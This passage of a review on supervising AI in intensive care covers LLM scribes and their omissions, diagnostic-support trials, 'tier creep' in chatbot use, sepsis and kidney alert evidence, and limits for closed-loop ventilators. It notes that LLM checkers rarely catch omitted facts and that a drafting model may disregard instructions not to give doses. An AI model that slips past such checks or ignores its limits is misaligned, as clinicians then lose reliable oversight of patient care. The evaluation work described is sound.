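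The closest measurement for intensive care comes from Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. They simulated rounds in a real ICU, had two language models write progress notes from the transcripts, and compared each note with a list of the key facts discussed.

| Result across five cases | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
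|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69% | 80% |
| Omitted | 22% | 9% |
| Partly wrong or incomplete | 8% | 6% |
| Added without basis | 1% | 4% |

The newer model omitted significantly less. It also made more unfounded additions, but that increase could be due to chance. Both models left out a nurse's concern about isolating a patient for possible flu and a patient's home use of the opioid oxycodone. The plan section contained the most errors. The raters judged that most errors had little or no potential for harm, but five cases are too few to show how often dangerous errors would occur. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

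Clinicians make mistakes in summaries too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated primary care records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. A fair test of a summarisation tool therefore compares its output, not with a perfect summary, but with those the unit's own doctors write when tired.

### Checking from the record to the page

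A doctor can check a false statement, but she has to go back to the record to discover that something was left out, such as the woman's penicillin reaction.

Language models struggle with omissions for a similar reason. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in accurate notes of medical consultations, then tested whether AI checkers would score the flawed note below the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

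The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, so human reviewers may not share the checkers' weakness with omissions.

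A doctor can follow the same order. Before opening the summary, she reads the record and lists what the summary must contain: allergies, current infusions, fluid balance, new results, overnight events, the nurse's concerns, limits on treatment and tests still awaited. She looks for each item in the summary, then traces every statement that could change today's treatment back to its source. If, to use invented figures, eight items and six statements take 30 seconds each, the check takes seven minutes per patient, or 35 minutes for five. The summary saves time only if preparing for the round without it would take longer.

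The unit can also make gaps in summaries easier to see. Devanand and colleagues suggest asking for a fixed structure, such as no more than six bullet points. A strict limit on length could increase omissions, so required headings seem safer. If the summary must have an allergy line, clinicians will ask about a blank one. In one of the simulated ICU cases, omissions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 32% to 18% as Verma and colleagues revised their instructions, partly by requiring a section on orders and medicines.

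Software may help find omissions in AI summaries. Lin and colleagues trained a program on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record clinicians would include in their own summaries. The program flags those that an AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten flags for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten flags per summary as clinically meaningful omissions. The automated check took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary.

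These were general medical patients, and the summaries covered whole admissions, so the number could be quite different for one night in an ICU. The program also learned from what clinicians usually wrote down, so it may miss the kinds of facts they usually left out. A flag is a good reason to open the record, but a summary without flags still needs checking.

### A guideline question on the round

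During the round, someone asks the model how much fluid the sepsis guideline recommends. The model's output, 30 mL per kilogram, matches the guideline, but this is a low-certainty suggestion for the first three hours, and the patient is well past them. A doctor who checks only the number will miss both the low certainty and the time limit.

Asking a model the same question again is a poor substitute for checking the guideline, because the model can repeat its mistake. Physician's Weekly reports on a test in which older models, including GPT-4o, answered critical care exam questions. Most of them scored higher than human physicians on a practice exam, but the models also gave some wrong answers consistently.

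Devanand and colleagues assign the model guideline summaries before the round and only documentation during and after it. This gives staff time to check the source. Asking the model a question during the round can still be reasonable if someone opens the guideline before the team decides. If nobody has time, the question should wait or go to the pharmacist.

### A diagnostic suggestion

The best evidence that a language model might help junior doctors diagnose critically ill patients comes from *A large language model improves clinicians' diagnostic performance in complex critical illness* (Wu, Huang and He, 2025). In March 2025, the researchers gave 48 difficult published cases to 32 critical care residents from six teaching hospitals. Half of the residents used ordinary resources such as PubMed. The other half also received an answer from DeepSeek-R1, a language model released that January.

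| | Correct first diagnosis | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Residents without AI | 27% (13 of 48) | 32 minutes |
| Residents with AI | 58% (28 of 48) | 16 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 60% (29 of 48) | – |

This benefit is large, and much larger than in the 2024 trial of 50 physicians, where access to a language model barely changed diagnostic scores. DeepSeek-R1 is a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. The physicians in 2024 also had to decide what to ask, whereas Wu and colleagues gave residents a finished answer from a standard prompt. Hospitals might therefore gain more from a well-designed standard prompt than from having staff write their own.

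The residents with AI were correct almost exactly as often as the model alone. They may have mostly adopted its answers, although the totals can't confirm this. If they did, the trial shows that good advice helps residents but gives little reassurance that they would catch bad advice. The cases were also tidier than real ones, because the researchers supplied each patient's history and results in a written summary. A model on the unit might be working from a record that is incomplete or wrong.

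Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared ward-round records written by physicians, DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek scored almost full marks for listing alternative diagnoses, but physicians did significantly better on the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to put the correct diagnosis among the alternatives instead of first, so a doctor should read the whole list.

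In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a specialised model, Qiyuan 3.0.1, with three general ones in an emergency ICU in Shenzhen. They concluded that accuracy below 70% was too low for the model to serve as an independent diagnostic standard. Models have improved quickly, so current ones may do better than these figures suggest, but even a stronger model depends on what staff have recorded.

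That is why someone must check the suggestion against the patient's condition. Réa-Neto and Vieira point out that when a patient on noradrenaline has low blood pressure, staff may blame widened blood vessels and overlook low blood volume, fluid pressing on the heart, weakened heart muscle or air trapped in the lungs by the ventilator. They recommend asking which finding contradicts the leading diagnosis, which diagnosis the team must not miss, and whether a treatment is masking the problem. For this woman, the intensivist could examine the heart with ultrasound and check the ventilator for signs of trapped air. Réa-Neto and Vieira acknowledge that nobody has shown that such questions reduce diagnostic errors, but the questions take little time and direct attention to information the model may not have.

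### The discharge letter

Discharge letters are in Tier 1, but the doctors on the next ward may never have met the patient and will use the letter to decide what to prescribe. The unit should therefore check the letter's medicines, allergies and follow-up plan as Tier 2 material. The rest can have a lighter review.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians rated them without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written each one. The AI's summaries were shorter and about as correct, but less complete. Each summary's two reviewers both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's, and they rejected nine of the AI's outright.

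The doctor should also check any reason given in the letter for a change in treatment. According to an AI summary in the primary care comparison, doctors had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. They had actually increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The dose was correct, so a reviewer who compared only the drug and dose with the chart would have missed the error.

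### Tier creep

Tier creep, the unnoticed drift from a low-risk task to a riskier one, can happen within a single conversation. In the invented example below, the junior doctor starts by preparing the woman's handover note.

| What the doctor asks for | What has changed | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| A handover note from her dictated findings | Nothing yet | 1 |
| A sentence explaining why the noradrenaline rate rose overnight | The model has to supply a cause that she didn't dictate | 2 |
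| The cause that best fits the latest results | The model is choosing between diagnoses | At least 2, and 3 if its choice would replace her judgement |
| What to do about it | The model is proposing treatment | 3 |
| A volume of fluid | The model is proposing a dose | 3 |
| The volume added to the plan in the note | The request looks like drafting again, but the note now contains the model's dose | 3 |

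The last request is particularly risky because it hides the earlier ones. The intensivist and the nurse will read "500 mL" as the junior doctor's own plan.

One sign of tier creep is that the doctor moves from asking the model to write or shorten something to asking it why, which or what next. Another is that she starts adding blood results that the document doesn't need. The clearest sign is an answer that contains a diagnosis, number or recommendation she didn't provide, or that changes how she would treat the patient.

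The decision aid by Devanand and colleagues includes a check on whether the clinician is still performing the task she started. The check is sensible, but a doctor who hasn't noticed that her task has changed is unlikely to make it. The hospital can help by providing separate tools for drafting and for clinical questions, and by instructing the drafting tool not to give doses or treatment advice. It should test those instructions, because a model may not always follow them. Staff should also label any clinical suggestion that stays in a note as AI-generated. Devanand and colleagues advise staff to stop using the model for a task if its output is implausible or potentially harmful, and to document and report what happened.

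### Scoring outputs with IMPACT

A unit needs agreed criteria to compare models or review a sample of their outputs. In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) propose 21 items in six domains.

| Domain | Items |
|---|---|
| Integration | Clear goals, relevance to the patient, use of evidence, clarity and consistency |
| Mastery | Correct clinical reasoning, openness about uncertainty, ethical standards |
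| Precision | Accuracy, up-to-date knowledge, specific recommendations, assessment of bias |
| Applicability | Practical steps, feasibility, suitability for the setting |
| Comprehensiveness | The full clinical situation, all relevant organ systems, benefits and harms, the patient's values |
| Timeliness | Recognition of urgency, order of priorities, timing and reassessment |

A group at National Taiwan University Hospital drafted the framework from existing tools for judging health information. After a symposium in October 2025, 58 panellists from 12 countries and regions reviewed it, and 42 of them voted that December. An item stayed if at least 30 voters called it necessary and at least 80% rated it relevant. Accuracy received all 42 votes. Three of the 24 proposed items failed, including next-step planning, which fell one vote short, and alternative options, which received 27 votes.

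The consensus was international, but 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan. The panel of 58 included only three ICU nurses and no patients, and there was only one round of voting. Yeh and colleagues have not yet shown that higher scores are associated with better patient outcomes.

IMPACT was designed for clinical advice and needs additions for other uses. Its accuracy item covers agreement with established medical evidence, but no item explicitly covers whether a summary matches the patient's record. A summary could score well on most items while leaving out the penicillin reaction. A unit could add a check for missing facts, and restore alternative options as a criterion when it evaluates diagnostic suggestions. Scoring 21 items at 15 seconds each takes more than five minutes, so IMPACT is better suited to a purchase decision or a monthly sample than to scoring every answer on a round.

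### Public chatbots on personal phones

Devanand and colleagues report that ICU clinicians already use language models informally. When a doctor uses a public chatbot on her phone, the hospital may have no record of the question or the answer, and so may be unable to reconstruct what happened if the advice contributes to an error.

Using a chatbot also puts the patient's privacy at risk, because the company that runs it may store what the doctor types or use it to train later models. Deleting the patient's name may not be enough. If the text describes a 58-year-old woman with septic shock and gives her hospital and admission date, someone who knows her could still identify her.

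A hospital could allow public chatbots for teaching material and general questions, with no patient information, and require its approved tool for everything else. This rule would be more workable than a total ban, which would be hard to enforce and could discourage staff from reporting mistakes. The approved tool has to be as quick to open as a chatbot on a phone, or staff on night shifts will have a strong reason to break the rule. Staff should also be able to report a mistake involving a public chatbot without automatically facing discipline.

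### Banning or supervising questions about doses and survival

Devanand and colleagues propose banning the use of language models for dosing and prognosis questions in routine care. Such a ban is easy to remember and doesn't depend on a tired doctor catching a fluently worded mistake. General-purpose models are also hard to validate for dosing, because doctors phrase the question differently and supply different facts. A hospital can much more thoroughly test a dose recommender that takes fixed inputs.

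The main argument for supervising this use rather than banning it is that the evidence behind the ban predates most of the models clinicians now use. If a current model recommends better doses than an unaided junior doctor, a ban could also harm patients. Staff may still ask a model for doses on their phones, without supervision.

The unit can treat looking up a dosing rule differently from choosing a patient's dose. A model may help a doctor find the page in the hospital's drug guide that gives the maximum dose in kidney failure, provided that the doctor or the pharmacist reads the page. The model should not choose the dose outside an approved pilot, which could provide the evidence to relax the ban.

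The case for a ban is stronger for prognosis, because acting on a wrong prediction can make it come true. If a model predicts that the woman is unlikely to survive and her doctors withdraw treatment, she will probably die, and the prediction will look correct. Her doctors may never learn that it was wrong, whereas they can see within minutes that a vasopressor dose was too high.

In the poisoning study, both language models scored higher than physicians for assessing prognosis. The researchers suggest that this may be because the models' write-ups were more comprehensive. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the models predicted survival more accurately.

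Alternatively, a statistical model can calculate the risk and a language model can explain it. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information* (2026) describes a system that did this with GPT-4o. Given one patient who died and one who survived, its statistical model would assign the higher risk to the patient who died about 83% of the time. These risk estimates may be useful for comparing groups of patients, but they are too uncertain for deciding whether to continue treating an individual patient.

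On present evidence, a unit should ban general-purpose models from choosing doses or predicting survival in routine care. It should review the ban whenever a pilot produces results from patients like its own. A good result for dosing would not justify lifting the ban on survival predictions, which need a separate study with enough follow-up to show who survived and whether the predictions changed patients' treatment.

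## Supervising alerts and machines that act without case-by-case approval

Staff can't approve sepsis alerts or a closed-loop ventilator's breaths one at a time, so the hospital has to do much of its supervising in advance by deciding who must respond to an alert and how much a machine may do on its own.

### Who responds, and how soon

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, sent its deterioration alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Rapid response teams are staff with critical care skills who go to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. In the Sepsis Watch system, a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output and escalates if necessary. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management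 in Sepsis* reports that this arrangement was associated with faster antibiotic treatment.

The bedside nurse knows the patient and is nearby, but may have another unstable patient or have stopped taking the alerts seriously. The rapid response team brings a fresh view and more authority, but its members have to leave other work to come. The table proposes a rule for each of three kinds of alert. The times in it are judgements, and a unit should adjust them to its staffing.

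| Alert | Who receives it | Required response | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert in the ICU | Bedside nurse | Examine the patient within 5 minutes and call the junior doctor about any new sign of infection or organ trouble | Nurse in charge, after 10 minutes |
| High deterioration score on a ward | Rapid response team | Check the record immediately and reach the bedside within 15 minutes, or record why a visit is unnecessary | Intensivist on call, after 5 minutes |
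| Kidney-injury alert | Junior doctor and pharmacist | Review fluids and any drugs that can damage the kidneys within 4 hours | Senior doctor, at the next round |

Clinicians can take longer to respond to the kidney alert because it usually depends on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood many hours after the injury begins.

### Why most alerts can be false

A sepsis alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger it, and its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. Even with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, most alerts can be false if few patients have sepsis. If 50 of 1,000 patients have it, the alert detects 40 of them and misses 10, but it also goes off for 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis. Staff receive 135 alerts, of which about 30% are correct.

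| Invented setting | Alerts | Cases found | Cases missed | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% have sepsis | 135 | 40 | 10 | 30% |
| Same alert, 1% have sepsis | 107 | 8 | 2 | 7% |
| Same alert, 20% have sepsis | 240 | 160 | 40 | 67% |
| 5% have sepsis, lower threshold (90% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | 235 | 45 | 5 | 19% |
| 5% have sepsis, higher threshold (60% sensitivity, 96% specificity) | 68 | 30 | 20 | 44% |

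The same software could be a nuisance on a surgical ward and fairly useful in a unit where sepsis is common. Lowering the alert threshold finds five more cases but adds 95 false alarms, or 19 for each extra case.

If a nurse spends ten minutes examining each patient, the 135 alerts in the first row take 22.5 hours, including nearly 16 hours on patients without sepsis. The chance that her next five alerts will all be false is about one in six. After five false alerts in a row, a nurse will find it hard to hurry to the sixth.

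The absence of an alert also affects the clinician. Of the 865 patients who trigger no alert, 10 (1.2%) have sepsis, compared with 5% of all patients, so she is right to be somewhat reassured. But she may then stop looking for sepsis and make omission errors by missing the cases the tool missed.

A hypothetical example shows how much the benefit of an alert depends on how nurses respond to it. Suppose nurses without the alert would recognise 30 of the 50 cases in time. If they respond to every alert and keep up their usual observations, they find 40 cases from alerts and 6 of the 10 that trigger no alert, for a total of 46. If they dismiss a quarter of the alerts and observe patients less, they find 30 cases from alerts and only 3 of the other 10. The total is then 33, just 3 more than without the alert, even though the software is the same.

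### What happened with the Epic sepsis models

Epic Systems, an electronic records company, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that 12% of the model's alerts were correct.

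Researchers often summarise the performance of such models with the area under the curve, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 0.63 and calls this substantially worse than the developer's figure.

Those results describe the first version. Epic released a second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 and outperformed the original at every site. In August 2025, Epic said that organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the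 old one.

The better model still produced mostly false alarms. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Because the software recalculates scores every 15 minutes, the same patient can trigger it repeatedly. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the total, but doing so can't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

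A hospital also can't copy another hospital's threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. All four health systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study's figures don't show how well it works in a hospital that installs it without that adjustment.

The 60% also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice. In Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alert would have warned in advance of only about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7). Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, but staff need to know that the model gives no reliable warning about them.

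In the cases the model caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Wong and colleagues did not report results for intensive care separately. The model performed worst at the two sites that consisted only of a specialist referral hospital, where patients are more complex, so an ICU should probably expect performance towards the lower end of the reported range until it has tested the model itself.

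### Whether a prompt response saves lives

Some of the best-known evidence on deaths comes from TREWS, another learned sepsis alert, which monitored 590,736 patients in five US hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert identified before they received antibiotics. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't.

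The result depends on the clinicians as much as on the model, because both groups had an alert. It is also less certain than the size of the study suggests, because response times were not randomized. Clinicians may respond fastest to patients with a clear infection, who are easier to treat, and slowest on wards with too few nurses. Statistical adjustment can account for differences in the patient record, but probably not for how busy the ward was at the time.

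A 2026 trial of a cardiac-arrest alert has the same weakness in a more serious form. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. The 48.4% whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the "guided" group, and the rest counted as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual-care group. But a patient who arrested an hour after the alert, before staff responded, would count as usual care. This sorting makes the guided group look better even if the reassessments achieve nothing. The trial shows more clearly that when a response was optional, staff did not reassess or treat about half of the patients within a day of the alert.

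Randomised studies avoid this problem and show that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. The 2026 review describes one study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An early warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai hospital, an alert based on machine learning raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

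Both sets of figures cover only patients who had sepsis, so they don't show how many patients without it received antibiotics because of an alert. A hospital needs that number to weigh the benefits of the alerts against their harms.

There is less evidence on deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients in practice. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, also from 2025, used the records of 718,000 patients in four English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death, not adjusted for existing trends or differences between patients, were 5% to 12% lower after sepsis screening began. After the researchers adjusted for the trends, the fall was significant in two of the three groups that had introduced screening tools.

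Trials have begun to test more specific alerts. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes PRECISE, a trial that uses a machine-learning model to find sepsis patients who may do better with a different type of fluid. The trial randomises eligible patients to usual care or to an alert that prompts the doctor to change the fluid order. A hospital considering an alert that proposes treatment should look for a similar randomised comparison with usual care.

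### The kidney alert that may have done harm

An alert that only passes on accurate information can still be associated with worse outcomes. Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested one in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), a randomised trial of 6,030 patients with a sudden loss of kidney function in six US hospitals. Clinicians saw the alert when they used the records of half the patients. The alert followed a fixed rule and used no learned model.

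Overall, the alerts made no clear difference. The kidney injury progressed, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, with 765 patients, the alert group did worse. Physician's Weekly reports death rates there of 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without. If the alerts caused that difference, they led to about one extra death for every 14 patients in the alert group.

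The alerts may not have caused the harm. The researchers had planned to look at each hospital separately, but an extreme result in a small part of a large trial can be due to chance. They also found no mechanism. Wilson wondered whether staff had given too much fluid or become distracted, but told Medical Xpress that "we don't have one clear culprit" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021). Even so, hospitals should not assume after this result that an extra alert is harmless.

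Later research has not settled the matter. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no significant effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Alerts were associated with 16% more dialysis, although the evidence for this was very uncertain. The extra dialysis could have been overtreatment or treatment that patients needed. Kidney injury progressed less often when alerts came with advice on what to do. This supports attaching a specific response to each alert, although the comparison was between different studies.

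The reported effects of kidney alerts seem to depend heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three randomised trials were less favourable, and two suggested harm in some groups.

### When a score calls the rapid response team

That history is a reason to treat a striking 2026 result with care. In NEJM AI in July, Thomas Nahass and colleagues reported on a system that sent alerts directly to rapid response teams in 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals. The alerts are based on the Epic Deterioration Index, a score calculated every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. When the score exceeds 60, the software sends a message to the team's phones. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links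 Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software suppresses the message if the patient is already receiving ICU-level or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

Among the study's 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate was 23.1% before the system was introduced and 18.6% afterward (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

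Pennic writes that the study "proved" the notifications caused the fall in deaths. Comparing patients before and after a change can't prove this, because anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed. Becker's notes that the group was also finishing installing a new record system. Staff may have measured vital signs more often afterwards. More patients with a brief, harmless abnormality would then have crossed the threshold, which would have lowered the death rate without saving anyone.

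Without adjustment, the odds of death fell by 24%, so differences between the patients explain part of the improvement. The adjusted reduction of 18% corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. Over the same period, 12.2 more patients per 100 had a rapid response call. By a rough calculation from these published figures, more than one in four of the extra calls would have had to save a life to explain the whole reduction. That seems too high, though some patients who would have had a call anyway may have had it earlier.

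The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* quotes the senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, who credits "the partnership around the algorithm". The hospitals had also spent several years testing thresholds and training clinicians, so their approach was quite different from buying the score and switching on the messages.

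Edelson (2024) compared six early warning scores and found that the Epic index, the score used in New Jersey, was among the worst, with an area under the curve of 0.808. The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, reached 0.831. If the New Jersey programme did save lives, the organised response was probably much of the reason.

Staff also kept more control than the phrase "automatic call" implies, because they still decided which patients to visit after the software sent its message. Every patient in the high-risk group had a high score, yet 62.5% of those stays involved no rapid response call after the system began. Suppression rules would account for some of these stays, and in others the team presumably looked at the record and decided not to go.

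*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same index with a stronger design, comparing patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below, who should be similar in most other ways. Among 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, the intervention was associated with a 10.4 percentage point lower rate of escalation (a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest). The study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome because ward nurses and doctors were supposed to act before one was needed, whereas the New Jersey system was meant to increase calls. A hospital has to decide whether it wants more or fewer calls before it can judge whether its alerts work.

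Researchers could learn more about how the alerts affect deaths by randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to start using them at different times. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, used a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups of patients rather than individuals, so such trials are practical. Pinsky and colleagues also prefer randomised trials and natural experiments to simple before-and-after comparisons.

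Rules that suppress alerts also need supervision. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, describes a pager that checks patients every 20 minutes and, after a first alert, silences further ones for six hours. If a patient triggers an alert at 8 p.m., looks well when the nurse arrives and collapses at 10 p.m., the pager stays silent until 2 a.m. A second rule could allow another alert within the six hours if the patient's score rises by a set amount. The New Jersey researchers are now studying patients whose scores rise rapidly, which could help to choose that amount.

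### Ventilators that adjust themselves

An alert affects treatment only if a clinician acts on it, but a closed-loop ventilator keeps adjusting treatment whether or not anyone is watching. One widely studied system, INTELLiVENT-ASV, adjusts the size and rate of breaths, the oxygen level and the pressure between breaths. It uses equations and rules that engineers wrote, rather than a model trained on patient records.

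The ACTiVE trial randomised about 1,200 ICU patients to this system or to conventional ventilation. Automatic control did not significantly increase the number of days patients were alive and off the ventilator during the first 28. Because that outcome combines everything that happened to a patient over four weeks, it doesn't show whether a unit's own nurses would notice a faulty sensor in time. A unit that adopts the system to save work would also have to measure whether it does.

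Learned models for ventilation remain mostly advisory, and they are harder to test than fixed rules. An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out what the machine will do if the oxygen reading falls to 85%. To test a learned model, she has to try many combinations of readings, and she may still miss one that produces a dangerous response. If a unit lets a learned model control a ventilator, separate software with fixed rules should enforce the outer limits on the ventilator's settings, so that an update to the model can't change them.

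### Supervision by limits

A unit can record what a machine may do and under what conditions. Liu and Liu call this record an "automation scope of practice", and propose withholding, downgrading or suspending the machine's actions when those conditions aren't met. The limits below apply the idea to the woman with septic shock, who is 165 cm tall. The values are invented, and a doctor would have to set the real ones for each patient.

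| What the machine controls | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the air she breathes | 40% to 70%, with an alarm at 60% | The minimum protects her if the finger probe reads too high. |
| Size of each breath | No more than 340 mL | Protects her lungs from overstretching |
| Pressure in the lungs | No more than 30 cm H2O | Follows the sepsis guideline |
| Speed of change | Alarm if the oxygen setting changes by 10 points in 15 minutes | Brings a nurse while there is still room to act |
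| Missing or implausible readings | Keep the current settings and sound an alarm | Stops the machine from acting on a bad signal |

A wrong entry can make the limits unsafe. The guideline's 6 mL per kilogram refers to a weight predicted from height and sex, because lungs don't grow when a person gains weight. For this woman the predicted weight is 45.5 + 0.91 × (165 − 152.4) ≈ 57 kg, which gives a limit of about 340 mL. If someone entered her actual weight of 70 kg, the limit would be 420 mL, and the machine could give breaths almost a quarter too large without sounding an alarm. A second person should therefore check the entries when staff start automatic control.

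Strict limits can also do harm. If a patient's lungs suddenly get worse, a maximum of 70% oxygen might not be enough. An alarm that sounds before the machine reaches that maximum gives the nurse a chance to call a doctor, who can raise the limit.

The alarm at 60% also helps reveal deterioration that a closed-loop machine can mask by compensating for it. If the woman's lungs fail slowly overnight, the machine raises her oxygen from 40% to 60% and the monitor shows the same healthy reading throughout. A nurse who watches only the patient's numbers will see nothing wrong until the machine can't compensate any further, so the nurse needs an alarm on what the machine is doing.

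Two machines treating the same patient can also mask a problem. Higher pressure in the chest can lower blood pressure, and a second closed-loop system controlling the noradrenaline pump would respond by giving more of the drug. Each machine could stay within its own limits while together they pushed up both treatments. Liu and Liu include interacting systems in their list of what needs controls. A unit could start by allowing only one closed-loop machine per patient.

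### Time to take over

Limits work only if someone can step in before harm occurs. In a hypothetical fault, a blocked sensor reads the carbon dioxide in the woman's breath as too low, and the machine responds by giving her less air. Her carbon dioxide would reach a dangerous level after about 20 minutes.

| Step | Nurse nearby | Nurse in another patient's isolation room |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
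| Nurse reaches the bed | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| She works out what is wrong | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| She switches to fixed settings | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |

The machine and the nurse's skill are the same in both columns, but in the second column she is a minute too late. The unit could raise the minimum amount of air so that the danger takes longer to develop, or make the alarm more sensitive, which would cause more false alarms. It could also require another nurse to cover the bed. If none of these is possible on a given night, the unit should return the machine to fixed settings before the nurse leaves.

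Staff need a plan for returning to manual control. Freezing the machine's latest settings is reasonable when the nurse wants to take over, but not after a sensor fault, when the machine may have based those settings on wrong readings. A doctor could choose a fallback setting each morning and evening and display it on the machine. The setting needs regular updates because one from two days ago might be far too weak for a patient who has since got worse.

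Staff also lose practice. A nurse who works 150 twelve-hour shifts a year, and looks after a patient on automatic ventilation during half of them, spends the equivalent of 37.5 full days a year with these machines. If staff have to take over from the machine once in every 50 days of ventilation, she will do it about once every 16 months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away an operator's routine practice, yet she must still take control when conditions are unusual.

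Attention fades for a similar reason, because a nurse told to watch a machine that is nearly always right has nothing to do. A small regular task may work better. Every two hours, she could compare the machine's settings with the earlier ones and note whether it is giving more support. At a minute per check, this would take 12 minutes over a twelve-hour shift with two patients. Nobody has shown that these checks prevent late takeovers, but they would at least reveal slow deterioration that the monitor doesn't show. Planned periods of manual control in stable patients would keep clinicians' skills fresher, with a small risk that the settings would suit the patient less well during those periods.

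### Ignored alerts, reflex obedience and late takeover

These systems fail in different ways, and a measure against one failure can cause another.

| Failure | What makes it likely | What the unit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore a correct alert | Many false alarms, or no required response | Raise the threshold, silence repeats and name a second recipient |
| Staff treat every alert as a diagnosis | Targets for treatment, or blame for not acting | Let the alert require an examination and nothing more |
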